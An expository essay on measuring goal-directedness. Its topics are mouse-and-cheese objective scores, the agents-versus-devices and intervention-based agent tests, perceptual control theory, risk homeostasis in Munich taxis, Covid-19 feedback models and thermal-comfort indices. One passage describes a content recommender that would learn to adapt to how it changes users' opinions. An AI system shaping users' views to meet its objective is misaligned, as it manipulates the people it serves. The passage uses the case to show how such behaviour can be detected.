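These differences can affect the score. Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese when it is hungry and moves at random when it has just eaten. If we test it only when it is hungry, "any cheese" and "an end to hunger" both score 0.69. If it has just eaten in half of the tests, it goes to the cheese 75% of the time overall. The best prediction from "any cheese" is then a 75% chance of going to the cheese in every test, which scores 0.13. "An end to hunger" predicts every move correctly when the mouse is hungry and gives a 50% chance of going to the cheese when it isn't, which scores 0.35.

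These scores depend on which objectives we compare, which variables we record and which tests we run. Once we have stated these, the mouse's behaviour determines the scores, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same ones. It is a fact about this mouse that hunger predicts its behaviour better than cheese does. Rajcic and Søgaard say that a measurement of this kind reveals only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. That seems correct, but a relation can still be objective, as the distance between two towns is.

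A high score still doesn't show that an objective is the system's goal, because a better candidate may be missing from the list. This matters most to people who want to know whether an AI system has developed a goal that nobody suspected, which Rajcic and Søgaard consider a main reason for measuring goals. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the score can be misleadingly low when nobody has measured the variable that the system's goal depends on. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions, so the two sides disagree less than the critique's title suggests.

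More tests of the same kind won't always separate two objectives, either. If the mouse is hungry in every test and can end its hunger only by eating the cheese, it must score at least as high for cheese as for ending hunger. MacDermott and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It holds whenever, once we know whether the mouse ate the cheese, also knowing which direction it chose doesn't help us predict whether it is still hungry. The mouse that had sometimes just eaten doesn't meet this condition, because its hunger beforehand affects both its choice and its hunger afterwards. When the result holds, a system that is aiming at something next week must also appear to be aiming at something tomorrow. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal without waiting a week, but may mistake a means for an end.

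One could also look for the objective inside the system, in the hope of avoiding the choice of candidates. To test this approach, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained other programs to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learnt, and these did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But the experiment shows only that these particular programs couldn't find the information in the weights. It may still be there, since someone could probably have told the networks apart by giving each one examples from both tasks and checking which it sorted correctly.

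They also point out that a goal need not be entirely inside the system. A mouse may have learnt to look for something yellow, but we would still say it is after cheese. The colour is then a proxy for cheese, and a complete map of the mouse's brain might contain "yellow" but nothing about cheese.

### Agents and devices

Beating a coin toss is a low standard, and a simple mechanical rule is a stronger competitor. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two kinds of explanation directly. They describe a system as an "agent" if they explain it by an objective that it pursues, and as a "device" if they explain it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs. If both explanations are equally likely at the start, then after observing the system

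probability that it is an agent = G/(G + D),

where G is the probability that the agent explanations give to the observed behaviour, and D is the probability that the device explanations give to it. Each is an average over many candidates. A class of explanations that could fit almost anything therefore gives a low probability to what actually happened.

They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. One explanation treats the triangle as a device that uses a table to look up its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. The other treats it as an agent heading for one of the balloons. In both cases the triangle may make errors. The numbers below show how badly each explanation fits, as the negative logarithm of the probability, so lower is better.

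| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours the agent explanation by more than 900 to 1. Even the roundabout path favours it, because a random walk or a simple rule would be unlikely to reach that balloon. The method gives the triangle that moved at random a 92% probability of being a device, although neither explanation fits it well. It compares only these two explanations, so it can give a confident answer when both fit poorly.

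The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. In another test, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned back for a different one. When agents could not change their goals, the device explanation scored 64.5 and the agent explanation 92.1, where lower is better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the agent explanation's score dropped to 30.3, making it the better of the two. They accept this kind of dependence and call the probability subjective.

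A thermostat is a borderline case on this approach, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a high level, is a clearer case. A mechanical description of the network that chooses its moves is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and lets us predict a lot about how it plays.

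An objective does make the description of AlphaGo shorter, but we could rewrite that description as a rule for a device, "play the move most likely to win", and say that the device has no wants. AlphaGo therefore doesn't clearly refute Armstrong and Mindermann. Orseau and colleagues recognise this problem. If only the length of the program counts, describing an agent as a device never adds more than a fixed amount, because the device's program can include a general simulator of agents. They suggest counting computing time as well, so that running the simulator adds to the total. The reason to use an objective is then that it predicts the moves quickly, which is close to Dennett's reason for adopting the intentional stance.

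### Changing what the actions do

A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Its position is optimal for reducing the flow of water, so an observer who considers only its behaviour might take it for an agent that wants to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example against the method of Orseau and colleagues. It adds that looking for a shorter description doesn't help when the system makes only one choice between two options, because its behaviour already has the shortest possible description.

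Their own test is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The rock would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it fails. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price, so it passes.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right, but slips to the opposite side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse has to choose without seeing it. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, while choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, choosing left becomes the better way to end up on the right. If the mouse switches to left after enough trials to discover the change, its choice depended on what the choice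 would achieve.

The same method can separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenters deliver the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse stops adjusting its choice to the state of the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. If it keeps adjusting, it wanted to be on one side for some other reason. We could also test whether the mouse wants the cheese only because it is hungry, by feeding it regardless of what it does and seeing whether it still adjusts to where the cheese is.

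A thermostat fails the test because, if someone modifies the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The control law u = −3x fails too. If the plant became dx/dt = x − u, the same law would drive x away from zero four times as fast as it would move with no control. An engineer who knew about the change and wanted to minimise 3x² + u² would reverse the sign and use u = 3x.

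Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction. On their definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is, because the designers would have built it differently if turning on the heater cooled the room. Most systems trained by reinforcement learning are similar, in that training in a different environment would have produced different behaviour, but the behaviour no longer adapts once training is over. On this view, simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them, which for *E. coli* would presumably be natural selection.

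It isn't always clear what counts as a change of rule. A thermostat that tries the heater both ways and keeps whichever setting brings the room closer to the target would pass the test, since it would adapt to a heater that cools. But we could also describe it as following one fixed rule, "try both and keep the better one". MacDermott and colleagues make this objection to the formal version of the test. That version divides the variables in a causal model into ordinary ones and "mechanism" ones, which determine how the ordinary ones behave, but it gives no criterion for the division. The same mouse counts as an agent if the modeller includes mechanism variables, but not otherwise.

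Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every agent and its objective, but the proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, which is the assumption Armstrong and Mindermann warned about. A mouse that wanted the cheese but was slow to learn about ice might look as if it had no interest in cheese. The proof also assumes that different agents have different objectives. If a person and a robot assistant share an objective, the procedure treats them as a single agent.

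Even so, intervening can reveal an objective that nobody intended. Some researchers had proposed a content recommender that would not try to change its users' opinions. It would aim for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, so changing those opinions did not seem to help it meet its objective. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if people reacted differently to recommendations. If engineers had fitted the model to past clicks, its predictions would change, and the recommender would learn to recommend different things. It would then be adapting to how it influences people, which is what the test is meant to detect. If the model were built in some other way, the recommender might not adapt like this. The two recommenders could have the same diagram of parts, so we can tell them apart only by asking how each would respond if people's reactions changed.

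Behavioural scores can also be combined with interventions. Two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if one early choice takes them into different surroundings, and an objective may predict behaviour well in one setting only because it usually coincides with the real objective. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating their score on behaviour after interventions as well, but leave this to future work. An objective that still predicted the mouse's behaviour after changes to the ice, the food and the mouse's hunger would have much better support than one that had predicted it only in the original grid.

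Any such experiment requires the system to find out about the change. A mouse may need many trials to learn that the ice is different, and a fixed control law cannot learn it. People are much easier to test, because an experimenter can tell them about the change.

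## People: from tracking a cursor to holding risk constant

An experimenter can also tell people what to aim at. In a tracking task, a person uses a joystick to keep a cursor on a mark while a computer pushes the cursor at random. The target is about as concrete as a thermostat setting, and the experimenter already knows it, so tracking is a good way to test a method for finding people's targets before using it on people who were given no instructions.

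The method belongs to perceptual control theory, which the control engineer William Powers began to develop in the 1950s. The theory holds that people act to keep their perceptions close to internal reference values. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) complained that psychologists had dismissed control theory as a mere analogy with machines, and that those who used it had misidentified its signals.

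### Inside the person or on the screen

Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, describes control of this kind with two equations. If we simplify them so that a millimetre of joystick movement moves the cursor by a millimetre, they become

action = G(reference − perception)

perception = action + disturbance,

where G is the gain. Both hold at the same time, so we have to solve them together, which gives

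perception = (G × reference + disturbance)/(1 + G).

Suppose the reference is 0 and G is 99. A disturbance that would otherwise move the cursor 50 mm from the mark leaves it only 0.5 mm away. The action is −49.5 mm, almost equal and opposite to the disturbance. We could therefore learn a lot about what the computer did from a record of the joystick alone, but very little about what the person wanted.

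People respond after a delay, so a gain of 99 that acted instantly would be unrealistic. The standard tracking model in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control of motion-extrapolated position* compares the distance between cursor and target a moment ago with a reference, and uses the result to adjust the previous output. The model represents the reference as a separate quantity, although one would expect it to be zero because the experimenters had told people to keep the distance at zero.

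In their diagrams, engineers who study pilots and gunners usually put the reference in the person's surroundings, for example as the mark on the screen, and treat the person as a device that turns errors into movements. Marken and Powers put it inside the person. They have a good argument. Someone who gets bored might decide to hold the cursor 2 cm to the left of the mark. The mark would be where it was before, but the person would now use the joystick to oppose any movement away from the new position. Marken reports that Powers accepted that his opponents' choice does no practical harm if the aim is only to stop pilots from flying into the ground.

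### The test for the controlled variable

Powers's test for what someone is controlling starts with a guess. The experimenter disturbs the guessed variable, calculates how much it would move if nobody were controlling it, and compares this with how much it actually moves.

Suppose a joystick moves two cursors, A and B, by the same amount, and a computer adds a separate random disturbance to each, with a typical size (standard deviation) of 40 mm. A woman has privately chosen to hold A still, and her joystick movements also have a typical size of about 40 mm. If her movements were unrelated to a cursor's disturbance, that cursor would typically stray by √(40² + 40²), or about 57 mm. B strays by 57 mm, so the experimenter rejects the guess that she is controlling B. A strays by only 4 mm even though it isn't stuck, so she is probably controlling it. The experimenter can check by hiding A from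 her and seeing whether it starts to wander.

The test also works if she wants A to move. If she makes it sway slowly from side to side, her joystick movements will combine the swaying with an almost exact cancellation of A's disturbance, and they will still be unrelated to B's disturbance.

*A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015) describes the tracking experiments that Powers published in 1978. Participants kept a cursor in one place or moving at a certain speed. As in Kennaway's simulation, their joystick movements typically correlated highly with the disturbance but little with the cursor's position. A computer could use these correlations to work out which variable each participant was controlling. Marken later replicated the findings with other variables, such as the distance between two objects. Powers also published a version in *The Nature of Robots* (1979) for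 readers of the computer magazine *BYTE* to try at home.

Supporters of the theory also build a model of each person and compare its joystick movements with the person's. They often report correlations above 0.99. These are extraordinarily high for psychology, but they are weak evidence for the model, because anyone who tracks well will move the joystick much as any model that tracks well does, whatever happens inside either of them. In the example with two cursors, a perfect controller would move the joystick by exactly the opposite of A's disturbance. If the remaining 4 mm of the woman's movement is unrelated to the disturbance, her movements have a correlation of 40/√(40² + 4²), or 0.995, with the perfect controller's.

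These models also pass a harder test by capturing something stable about how each person tracks. *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity and parameter consistency* (Parker, Tyson and colleagues, 2017) reports a study in which twenty adults followed a moving target in three blocks of 15 one-minute trials, with the last block a week after the others. A model was fitted to each person's first block and used to predict the later ones. It predicted that person's movements better than models fitted to other people did. The estimated parameters were also consistent over time, with reliability coefficients between 0.88 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

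The same approach has had some success outside tracking. In Marken's model of baseball fielders, the fielder runs so as to control the sideways displacement and velocity of the ball's image on the retina. Mansell and Carey report that the model fielder gets to the right place without predicting where the ball will land. The loop controls the image, though a spectator would say the fielder wants to catch the ball. Animals protecting their food from thieves seem to do something similar. In frame-by-frame analyses of rats and cockroaches, Sergio Pellis and Heather Bell found that the animal with the food varied its movements to keep a minimum distance from the robber.

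None of this shows that people consist entirely of control systems. A desktop computer can imitate a thermostat with a few lines of code, but that doesn't mean control loops explain everything else it does. *The Study of Living Control Systems* explains that laboratory tests typically use tracking because experimenters can easily identify and monitor all the variables. Most of what people want is much harder to monitor.

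### Nine levels

Powers arranged his loops in a hierarchy, in which a higher loop acts by setting the references of the loops below it. On an icy road, for example, a driver may increase her following distance from 30 to 60 metres. The loop that controls distance then sets a new speed, and lower loops set the tension in her leg muscles. No loop needs information about how the loops below it work.

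*Behavior*, an online summary of the 1973 book in which Powers set out the hierarchy, describes his nine levels. The table gives an example of each level and three things an experimenter would need for the test.

| Level | Example | Can we measure it? | A possible disturbance | Size of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Tension in a muscle | Yes | Add a weight | Newtons |
| Sensation | The taste of lemonade | Roughly, from sugar and acid | Add sugar | Points on a taster's scale |
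| Configuration | The position of a hand | Yes | Push a finger | Degrees or millimetres |
| Transition | A note that rises at a steady rate | Yes | Alter the sound the singer hears | Semitones a second |
| Sequence | Walking to the fridge | Yes, as steps in order | Put a chair in the way | Unclear: is one missed step worse than two in the wrong order? |
| Relationship | Distance from the car in front | Yes | The car in front brakes | Metres |
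| Program | Driving to work by a set of rules | Yes, if we know the rules | Close a road | Mostly right or wrong |
| Principle | Honesty | Only with an agreed scale | Offer money for a lie | No natural unit |
| System concept | Communism | Only with an agreed scale | Confiscate someone's pamphlets | No natural unit |

Higher-level objectives aren't always harder to specify. Distance from another car, at the sixth level, is as easy to measure as muscle tension at the first, and its error is easier to quantify than the error in a sequence of steps. Honesty is hard to specify because many different acts count as honest, and people disagree about how to compare them. Someone who tells one large lie and someone who tells ten small ones have both fallen short, but we can't say by how much until we choose a scale.

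The evidence also gets thinner at higher levels. For the middle levels, *Behavior* mentions an experiment in which researchers electrically stimulated neurons in cats. The same stimulation sometimes made a cat move one way and sometimes the opposite way. This makes sense if the neurons set a reference for a position rather than command a movement, because the movement then depends on where the cat starts. For the four highest levels, Powers offers very little evidence of this kind.

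Loops at the top of the hierarchy have no higher loop to set their references. *Behavior* suggests that these references may come from genes, early experience or chemical changes in the body, or from a learning process that reorganises the loops when control fails.

Two loops may also get incompatible references for the same variable. Powers gives the example of a man who wants to be nice and also wants to be strong and self-sufficient. Suppose his assertiveness ranges from 0 to 100, one loop has a reference of 20 and the other 80, and each pushes as hard as it can whenever it is more than 5 points off. Between 25 and 75 the pushes cancel, so his manner drifts with circumstances. The loops push him back only outside that range, when he has been provoked into rudeness or coaxed into friendliness. An observer might record an average of 50 and mistake it for his target. Powers calls such a value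 a "virtual reference level". The test for the controlled variable would reveal the mistake, because a nudge from 50 to 60 would meet no resistance.

### Lenin's pamphlets and a search for a partner

*Book Review*, an online review of Powers's book, accepts that control loops explain a good deal about muscles but doubts that anyone controls "communism". Suppose we hide Lenin's pen and paper. If he were controlling his level of communism, he should compensate by doing more of some other communist activity. But if he doesn't, a supporter of the theory can say he was really controlling his social status and may become a rock star instead. The reviewer concludes that the theory's higher levels are unfalsifiable.

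This is partly right. "Lenin controls his level of communism" is falsifiable if we state in advance which activities count and for how much, but "Lenin controls something" isn't, because we can always propose another variable. One reader replied that the experiment had already happened, since Lenin took to writing in invisible ink. That is evidence that he was determined to write, but a man who wanted status among revolutionaries might have done the same. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a situation in which spreading communism would lower his status.

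A critic who debated the theory online with Kennaway made a broader objection. To explain how someone finds a partner, the theory needs a reference, a perception to compare with it and a set of actions that reduce the difference. Kennaway answered that the reference is having a partner, and that the person perceives the lack of one and takes steps to find one. The critic replied that this only renames the problem. The hard part is specifying how a brain recognises a suitable partner and which steps will help, and the word "reference" would add nothing to an account that did so.

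Kennaway compared himself to the first person to propose that neurons do our thinking. That person couldn't have explained courtship either, and would sensibly have started with something simple, like vision in cats. Kennaway also pointed to tracking, where a model with about three fitted numbers reproduces an individual's performance, and those numbers change little over many years. The critic wasn't satisfied, because keeping two lines together on a screen is very different from courtship.

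Kennaway's reply defends the theory well as a research programme. It explains why supporters study joysticks first, and it would be unfair to reject a theory because it cannot yet explain everything. But the reply doesn't answer the objection about courtship. Until someone specifies the perception and the reference, the theory predicts only what we already knew, that the person will do something about being single.

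### Better brakes in Munich

*Book Review* also describes a hypothetical loop that controls "accident risk" by setting a driver's following distance. The psychologist Gerald Wilde had proposed something very similar in 1982, in his theory of risk homeostasis. According to the theory, drivers compare the risk they perceive with a target level they are willing to accept. If the road seems safer than that, they drive faster or pay less attention until the two match. The target depends on what people expect to gain and lose from riskier and safer behaviour. Wilde therefore expected better roads and brakes to have little lasting effect on accidents, but he thought rewards for safe driving could reduce them.

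A well-known test of the idea took place in Munich, where a taxi company had fitted part of its fleet with anti-lock brakes. These stop the wheels from locking, so that a driver can still steer while braking hard. Aschenbrenner and Biehl published the study in 1994, and Wilde describes it in *Target Risk*. Over three years the company's taxis had 747 accidents. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate than the others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

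The researchers also put hidden sensors in ten taxis of each kind and recorded 3,276 hours of driving. Extremely hard braking was more common in the taxis with anti-lock brakes. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a taxi had, found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and merged less carefully.

This is good evidence that the drivers compensated for their better brakes, but weaker evidence that they compensated fully, as a target would require. Even if two groups of equal size had split the accidents evenly, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% fewer accidents to 15% more, because of chance. Partial compensation would also fit a driver who resembles Watt's governor, which opposes a change without fully cancelling it. The target in Wilde's theory is also a level of perceived risk, and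 the study counted accidents without measuring perceived risk.

Drivers could even keep risk constant without having a target for it. Suppose that danger rises with the square of speed v and falls in proportion to the quality of the brakes b, and that each 10% increase in speed is worth the same to a driver. He chooses the speed that maximises

benefit − danger = ln v − v²/b.

The best speed satisfies 1/v = 2v/b, so the danger, v²/b, is always 1/2. If the brakes become twice as good, the driver goes 41% faster and is in as much danger as before, although he never compares the danger with 1/2. But if the benefit were v, the same brakes would make him drive twice as fast and double the danger. Wilde bases the target on expected gains and losses, so he could accept this model as a version of his theory. But then better brakes can change the target, and the theory no longer predicts a constant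 accident rate.

Critics of risk homeostasis object that an unmeasured target can fit any result. If accidents stay level after a new safety law, a defender can say that drivers have returned to their target. If accidents fall, the defender can say that the law lowered the target by making people more cautious, and if they rise, that something raised it. Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, reviewed the accident data in 1986 and concluded that they refuted the theory. Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, published a rebuttal in 1998.

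The theory is also harder to refute because "risk" can refer to different measures, just as "honesty" covers many different acts. If safer roads halve the number of deaths per kilometre and people respond by driving twice as far, the number of deaths per person stays the same. Defenders of the theory can then cite deaths per person as support, and critics can cite deaths per kilometre as evidence against it.

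The best remedy is to change the supposed target and predict the result in advance. Something like this happened in the fourth year of the Munich study, when the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with very bad records. Accidents fell sharply. Wilde's theory predicts a fall, but so does any theory in which people care about money and their jobs. A stronger test would be to predict how far accidents should fall, then check whether they return to the new level after another change to the brakes.

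### Covid-19 and the missing set point

During the Covid-19 pandemic, several people writing online applied the same idea to whole populations. They noticed that the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects, stayed close to 1 in many parts of the United States. Without precautions it would have been several times higher. They explained this by saying that the public was acting as a control system. When cases rose, governments imposed restrictions and people stayed at home, and when cases fell, both relaxed.

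Others complained that people were using "the control system" to explain whatever had just happened. One commenter pointed out that a control system has an input, an output and a set point, and that nobody had stated how strongly or how quickly the public would respond. Even an R of 1, the obvious candidate, doesn't work very well as a set point, because R would be about 1 if the public held cases near any constant number, whether a thousand a week or a hundred thousand.

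The strength of the response was also unknown. If a furnace keeps a room at 20 °C on mild nights, we still don't know how cold a night it could handle. At the end of 2020, one prominent writer warned that a more infectious variant could overwhelm the public's response and cause a severe wave between March and May 2021. But new cases in that period were only about a quarter or a fifth of their winter level. Without a stated limit on the response, it was hard to tell whether people had reacted more strongly than he expected or vaccines had prevented the wave.

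Jadbabaie, Sarker and Shah (2022), in *Current Implicit Policies May Not Eradicate COVID-19*, turned the idea into a model that can fail. Let I be the number of infections in a week and R₀ the initial value of R, which they estimate at 2.5. Each week people's behaviour multiplies R by a factor ρ, where

log ρ = β₁ log I + β₂(latest change in log I − log R₀) + β₃.

In the data β₁ and β₂ are negative, so people cut their contacts when there are many cases or when cases are rising fast. Infections are steady only when R and ρ both equal 1, which requires

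log I = (β₂ log R₀ − β₃)/β₁.

With the invented values β₁ = −0.05, β₂ = −0.5 and β₃ = 0.12, infections settle at about 105,000 a week. If β₁ is −0.06, a slightly stronger reaction, they settle at about 15,000. Nobody needs to have chosen either number. The steady level is an implicit target that depends on how the whole population reacts.

The model also explains how a population could offset a new variant. R accumulates people's reactions from week to week, much as the brake in Jenkin's governor accumulated the error. If a variant spreads 50% more easily, people with the same β values will keep cutting their contacts until infections return to the old level.

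Jadbabaie and colleagues fitted the three β values to the first 30 weeks of American data and predicted each later week from the weeks before it. The predictions explained 94.9% of the variation, compared with 94.2% for a forecast that combined many complex models. A high figure is easier to achieve than it may seem, because one week's cases usually resemble the last week's. Still, a standard epidemic model with three fixed parameters did worse in every state than predicting the average. The β values also correlated with data on people's movements across regions.

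They conclude that the disease would persist under the policies of the time, because the steady level of infections was above zero everywhere. The equation partly guarantees a level above zero, since log I has no finite value at zero infections, although a steady level below one infection would amount to eradication. They suggest reacting instead to the total number of cases since the start. That total never falls, so the public would have no reason to relax after a few weeks with few new cases.

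*There Is No Control System For COVID* argues that no such feedback could have been precise enough. People in Florida spent about 20% more time outside their homes than people in California, and by November 2020 about 20% of Floridians had been infected, against 12% of Californians. In a standard epidemic model, cutting Florida's transmission by 20% would have left only 0.75% infected, and a 3% cut would have matched California's 12%. The public probably couldn't have adjusted its behaviour so finely, because people learn about infections late and can't easily judge the effect of what they do.

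Delay is a difficulty for the control explanation. Stanford Bio-X describes a model in which people weigh social contact against the risk of disease, and infections fluctuate around an equilibrium. When information about the risk arrives late, the fluctuations become more chaotic. But a delay matters less when R is close to 1, because cases change slowly and old figures are still roughly right. The public also wouldn't have to get its behaviour exactly right at first, as long as it kept correcting in the right direction.

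*There Is No Control System For COVID* offers an alternative in which nobody reacts to anything. It supposes that only about a fifth of people are vulnerable to infection at any one time, and that who they are gradually changes. Infections fall once half of the vulnerable people are immune, and rise again as people who have never had the disease become vulnerable, so case numbers tend to stabilise by themselves, like the water in the bath.

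Data on people's behaviour might distinguish this explanation from control by the public, which a flat graph of cases can't do. To offset a variant that spreads 50% more easily, people would have had to cut their risky contacts by about a third. *There Is No Control System For COVID* looked for changes that large in data on close contacts and time away from home and found none, though such data wouldn't show whether people put on masks or opened windows.

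## Heating a building for temperature and for comfort

The owner of an office building chooses what the heating is for, whereas nobody had to choose the level at which weekly Covid-19 infections settled. The owner can tell the engineer to keep the rooms at 21 °C, keep the staff comfortable, or make the building a good place to work. Each instruction is more abstract than the one before, and probably closer to what the owner wants.

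An ordinary thermostat can carry out the first instruction. The engineer still has to decide where to put the sensor and whether a brief dip to 20 °C matters, but can state both decisions in metres, minutes and degrees.

### A vote that nobody casts

ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, defines thermal comfort in its Standard 55 as the "condition of mind that expresses satisfaction with the thermal environment". No sensor can measure a condition of mind, so engineers need a proxy, usually the predicted mean vote (PMV), which the Danish engineer Ole Fanger set out in a 1970 book. It estimates how a group of people would rate a room on average, on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), with 0 as neutral. According to *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019), Fanger's evidence came from 1,396 people in climate chambers, most of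 them of college age.

The calculation needs six inputs. Four describe the room: air temperature, air speed, humidity, and mean radiant temperature, which is roughly the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces. The other two describe the person. Metabolic rate is the heat the body produces, measured in met, where 1 met is the heat produced by someone sitting at rest. Clothing insulation is measured in clo, where 1 clo is about the insulation of trousers, a long-sleeved shirt and a jacket.

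From these inputs, the model works out how much heat the body produces and how much it would lose if its skin temperature and sweating were those of a comfortable person. Let L be the heat produced minus the heat lost, and M the metabolic rate, both in watts per square metre of skin. Then

PMV = (0.303·exp(−0.036·M) + 0.028) × L.

For someone at a desk, M is about 70 and the term in brackets is 0.053. A shortfall of 19 watts per square metre therefore lowers the predicted vote by one point.

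Fanger counted people as dissatisfied if they voted 2 or 3 on either side of neutral. A further formula turns the predicted mean vote into the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD):

PPD = 100 − 95·exp(−0.03353·PMV⁴ − 0.2179·PMV²).

At a PMV of 0, the exponential is 1 and the PPD is 5%, so we should expect one person in twenty to be dissatisfied even in the best room. At a PMV of 0.5, the exponent is −0.0021 − 0.0545, the exponential is 0.945, and the PPD is about 10%. The PPD rises to 26% at a PMV of 1 and 77% at a PMV of 2.

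The table applies Fanger's equations to five situations in the office, with 50% humidity and the walls at the same temperature as the air.

| Air temperature | Clothing | Activity | Air speed | PMV | PPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | Summer (0.5 clo) | At a desk (1.2 met) | 0.1 m/s | −1.12 | 31% |
| 21 °C | Winter (1 clo) | At a desk (1.2 met) | 0.1 m/s | −0.12 | 5% |
| 21 °C | Winter (1 clo) | On their feet (1.6 met) | 0.1 m/s | 0.46 | 9% |
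| 18 °C | Winter (1 clo) | On their feet (1.6 met) | 0.1 m/s | −0.02 | 5% |
| 26 °C | Summer (0.5 clo) | At a desk (1.2 met) | 0.3 m/s, from a fan | 0.00 | 5% |

A thermostat that holds a building at exactly 21 °C may therefore leave almost a third of the staff dissatisfied, and rooms that differ by eight degrees may suit their occupants equally well.

### Rooms that count as the same

The rooms at 18 °C and 26 °C are physically very different but interchangeable for comfort. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger, 2007) describes goals in terms of this kind of equivalence. A goal defines a class of lower-level operations that all produce the same outcome for that goal, within some tolerance. In the paper's main example, the bacteria *E. coli* and *Bacillus subtilis* have structurally different versions of the enzyme RNase P, but each version can replace the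 other in living cells, at least under standard growth conditions.

18 °C and 26 °C are equivalent only for the stated goal. The difference matters to someone who pays the gas bill or keeps chocolate in a desk drawer.

Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, gives the idea a simple mathematical form. Let S be the set of all detailed states of the building, and let C be the subset in the desired condition. Any process that takes every state in S to some state in C achieves the goal. A boiler, a stove or a cupboard full of jumpers could do this. A more abstract goal generally has a larger C, so the engineer has more ways to reach it.

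Auletta and colleagues also argue that such classes have real causal influence, because feedback makes the lower-level processes serve the goal. That seems right for the office only if something in the building responds to whether its state is in C. A thermostat responds to temperature, so the set of rooms at 21 °C can influence it. A computer with the right sensors could respond to the PMV. But the set of comfortable rooms has no influence on a boiler unless a person or a device can detect whether a room is comfortable. Auletta and colleagues say that people have built a thermostat's goal into it.

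An abstract target can be exact. Infinitely many combinations of temperature, clothing and air speed satisfy "PMV between −0.5 and 0.5", but a computer can calculate whether any given combination does. "Comfortable" is abstract and also vague, because people may disagree about whether a particular room is comfortable, and no calculation can resolve the disagreement.

### What the occupants said

The PMV is useful only to the extent that it matches the votes people actually cast. Cheung and colleagues tested the match on 56,771 records that had both a vote and a PMV, drawn from a database of more than 50 field studies around the world. They rounded each PMV to the nearest point on the scale and compared it with the occupant's vote.

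The PMV's predictions matched occupants' votes 34% of the time, and the average error was about one point. The PMV was most accurate when it predicted "neutral", at 43%. It was right 7% of the time when it predicted "cold" and 11% when it predicted "cool", both below the 14% expected from picking one of the seven votes at random. Occupants voted "neutral" in 23,035 of the records, so a model that always predicted "neutral" would have been right 41% of the time, more often than the PMV.

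This test is a little unfair to Fanger, who wanted to predict the average vote of a group. Even a model that knew every group's average exactly would be wrong about many individuals. But the averages didn't match well either. Cheung and colleagues found that

average vote = 0.41 × PMV + 0.16,

so people in rooms with a PMV of 2, which ought to feel warm, rated them at about 1 on average, or slightly warm. Inaccurate inputs may explain some of the mismatch, since the researchers in the field had to estimate clothing and activity. Cheung and colleagues reply that if trained researchers can't measure the inputs well enough, the index is not very practical for anyone else.

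The predictions of the percentage dissatisfied were no more accurate. The database doesn't record satisfaction, so Cheung and colleagues used a further proxy, whether people called the conditions acceptable. About a quarter of the votes were "unacceptable" both where the model predicted "neutral", for which the formula gives 5%, and where it predicted "cool" or "cold", for which the formula gives 77% or more. Most of the error came from predicting the votes rather than from the formula. When Cheung and colleagues put people's actual votes into the formula, the result was close to the observed share for people who felt neutral, slightly cool or slightly warm.

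Air temperature alone predicted votes correctly 35% of the time with cut-offs chosen by an engineer's judgement, and 43% with cut-offs chosen by a machine-learning program. The higher figure is only weak evidence that temperature predicts votes, because that version predicted "neutral" for everything from 18 to 30 °C, which is close to the lazy method. Still, the results show that adding five inputs to a proxy need not bring it closer to what people feel.

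A later test on 41,977 Chinese records, *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models*, found that the PMV was right 41.2% of the time in air-conditioned buildings and 31.9% in buildings without active heating or cooling. Standards bodies have drawn different conclusions from such evidence. ASHRAE dropped the PPD from the 2017 edition of its standard. The International Organization for Standardization kept both indices in the latest edition of its standard, *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), and deleted sections on how people adapt and differ.

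### Too warm, too cool, or both

The sign of a thermostat's error shows whether the room needs more heat or less. The PPD has no sign, because it adds together the people who are too warm and the people who are too cool. A PPD of 26% could mean a PMV of 1 or −1, and turning up the boiler would help at −1 but make things worse at 1.

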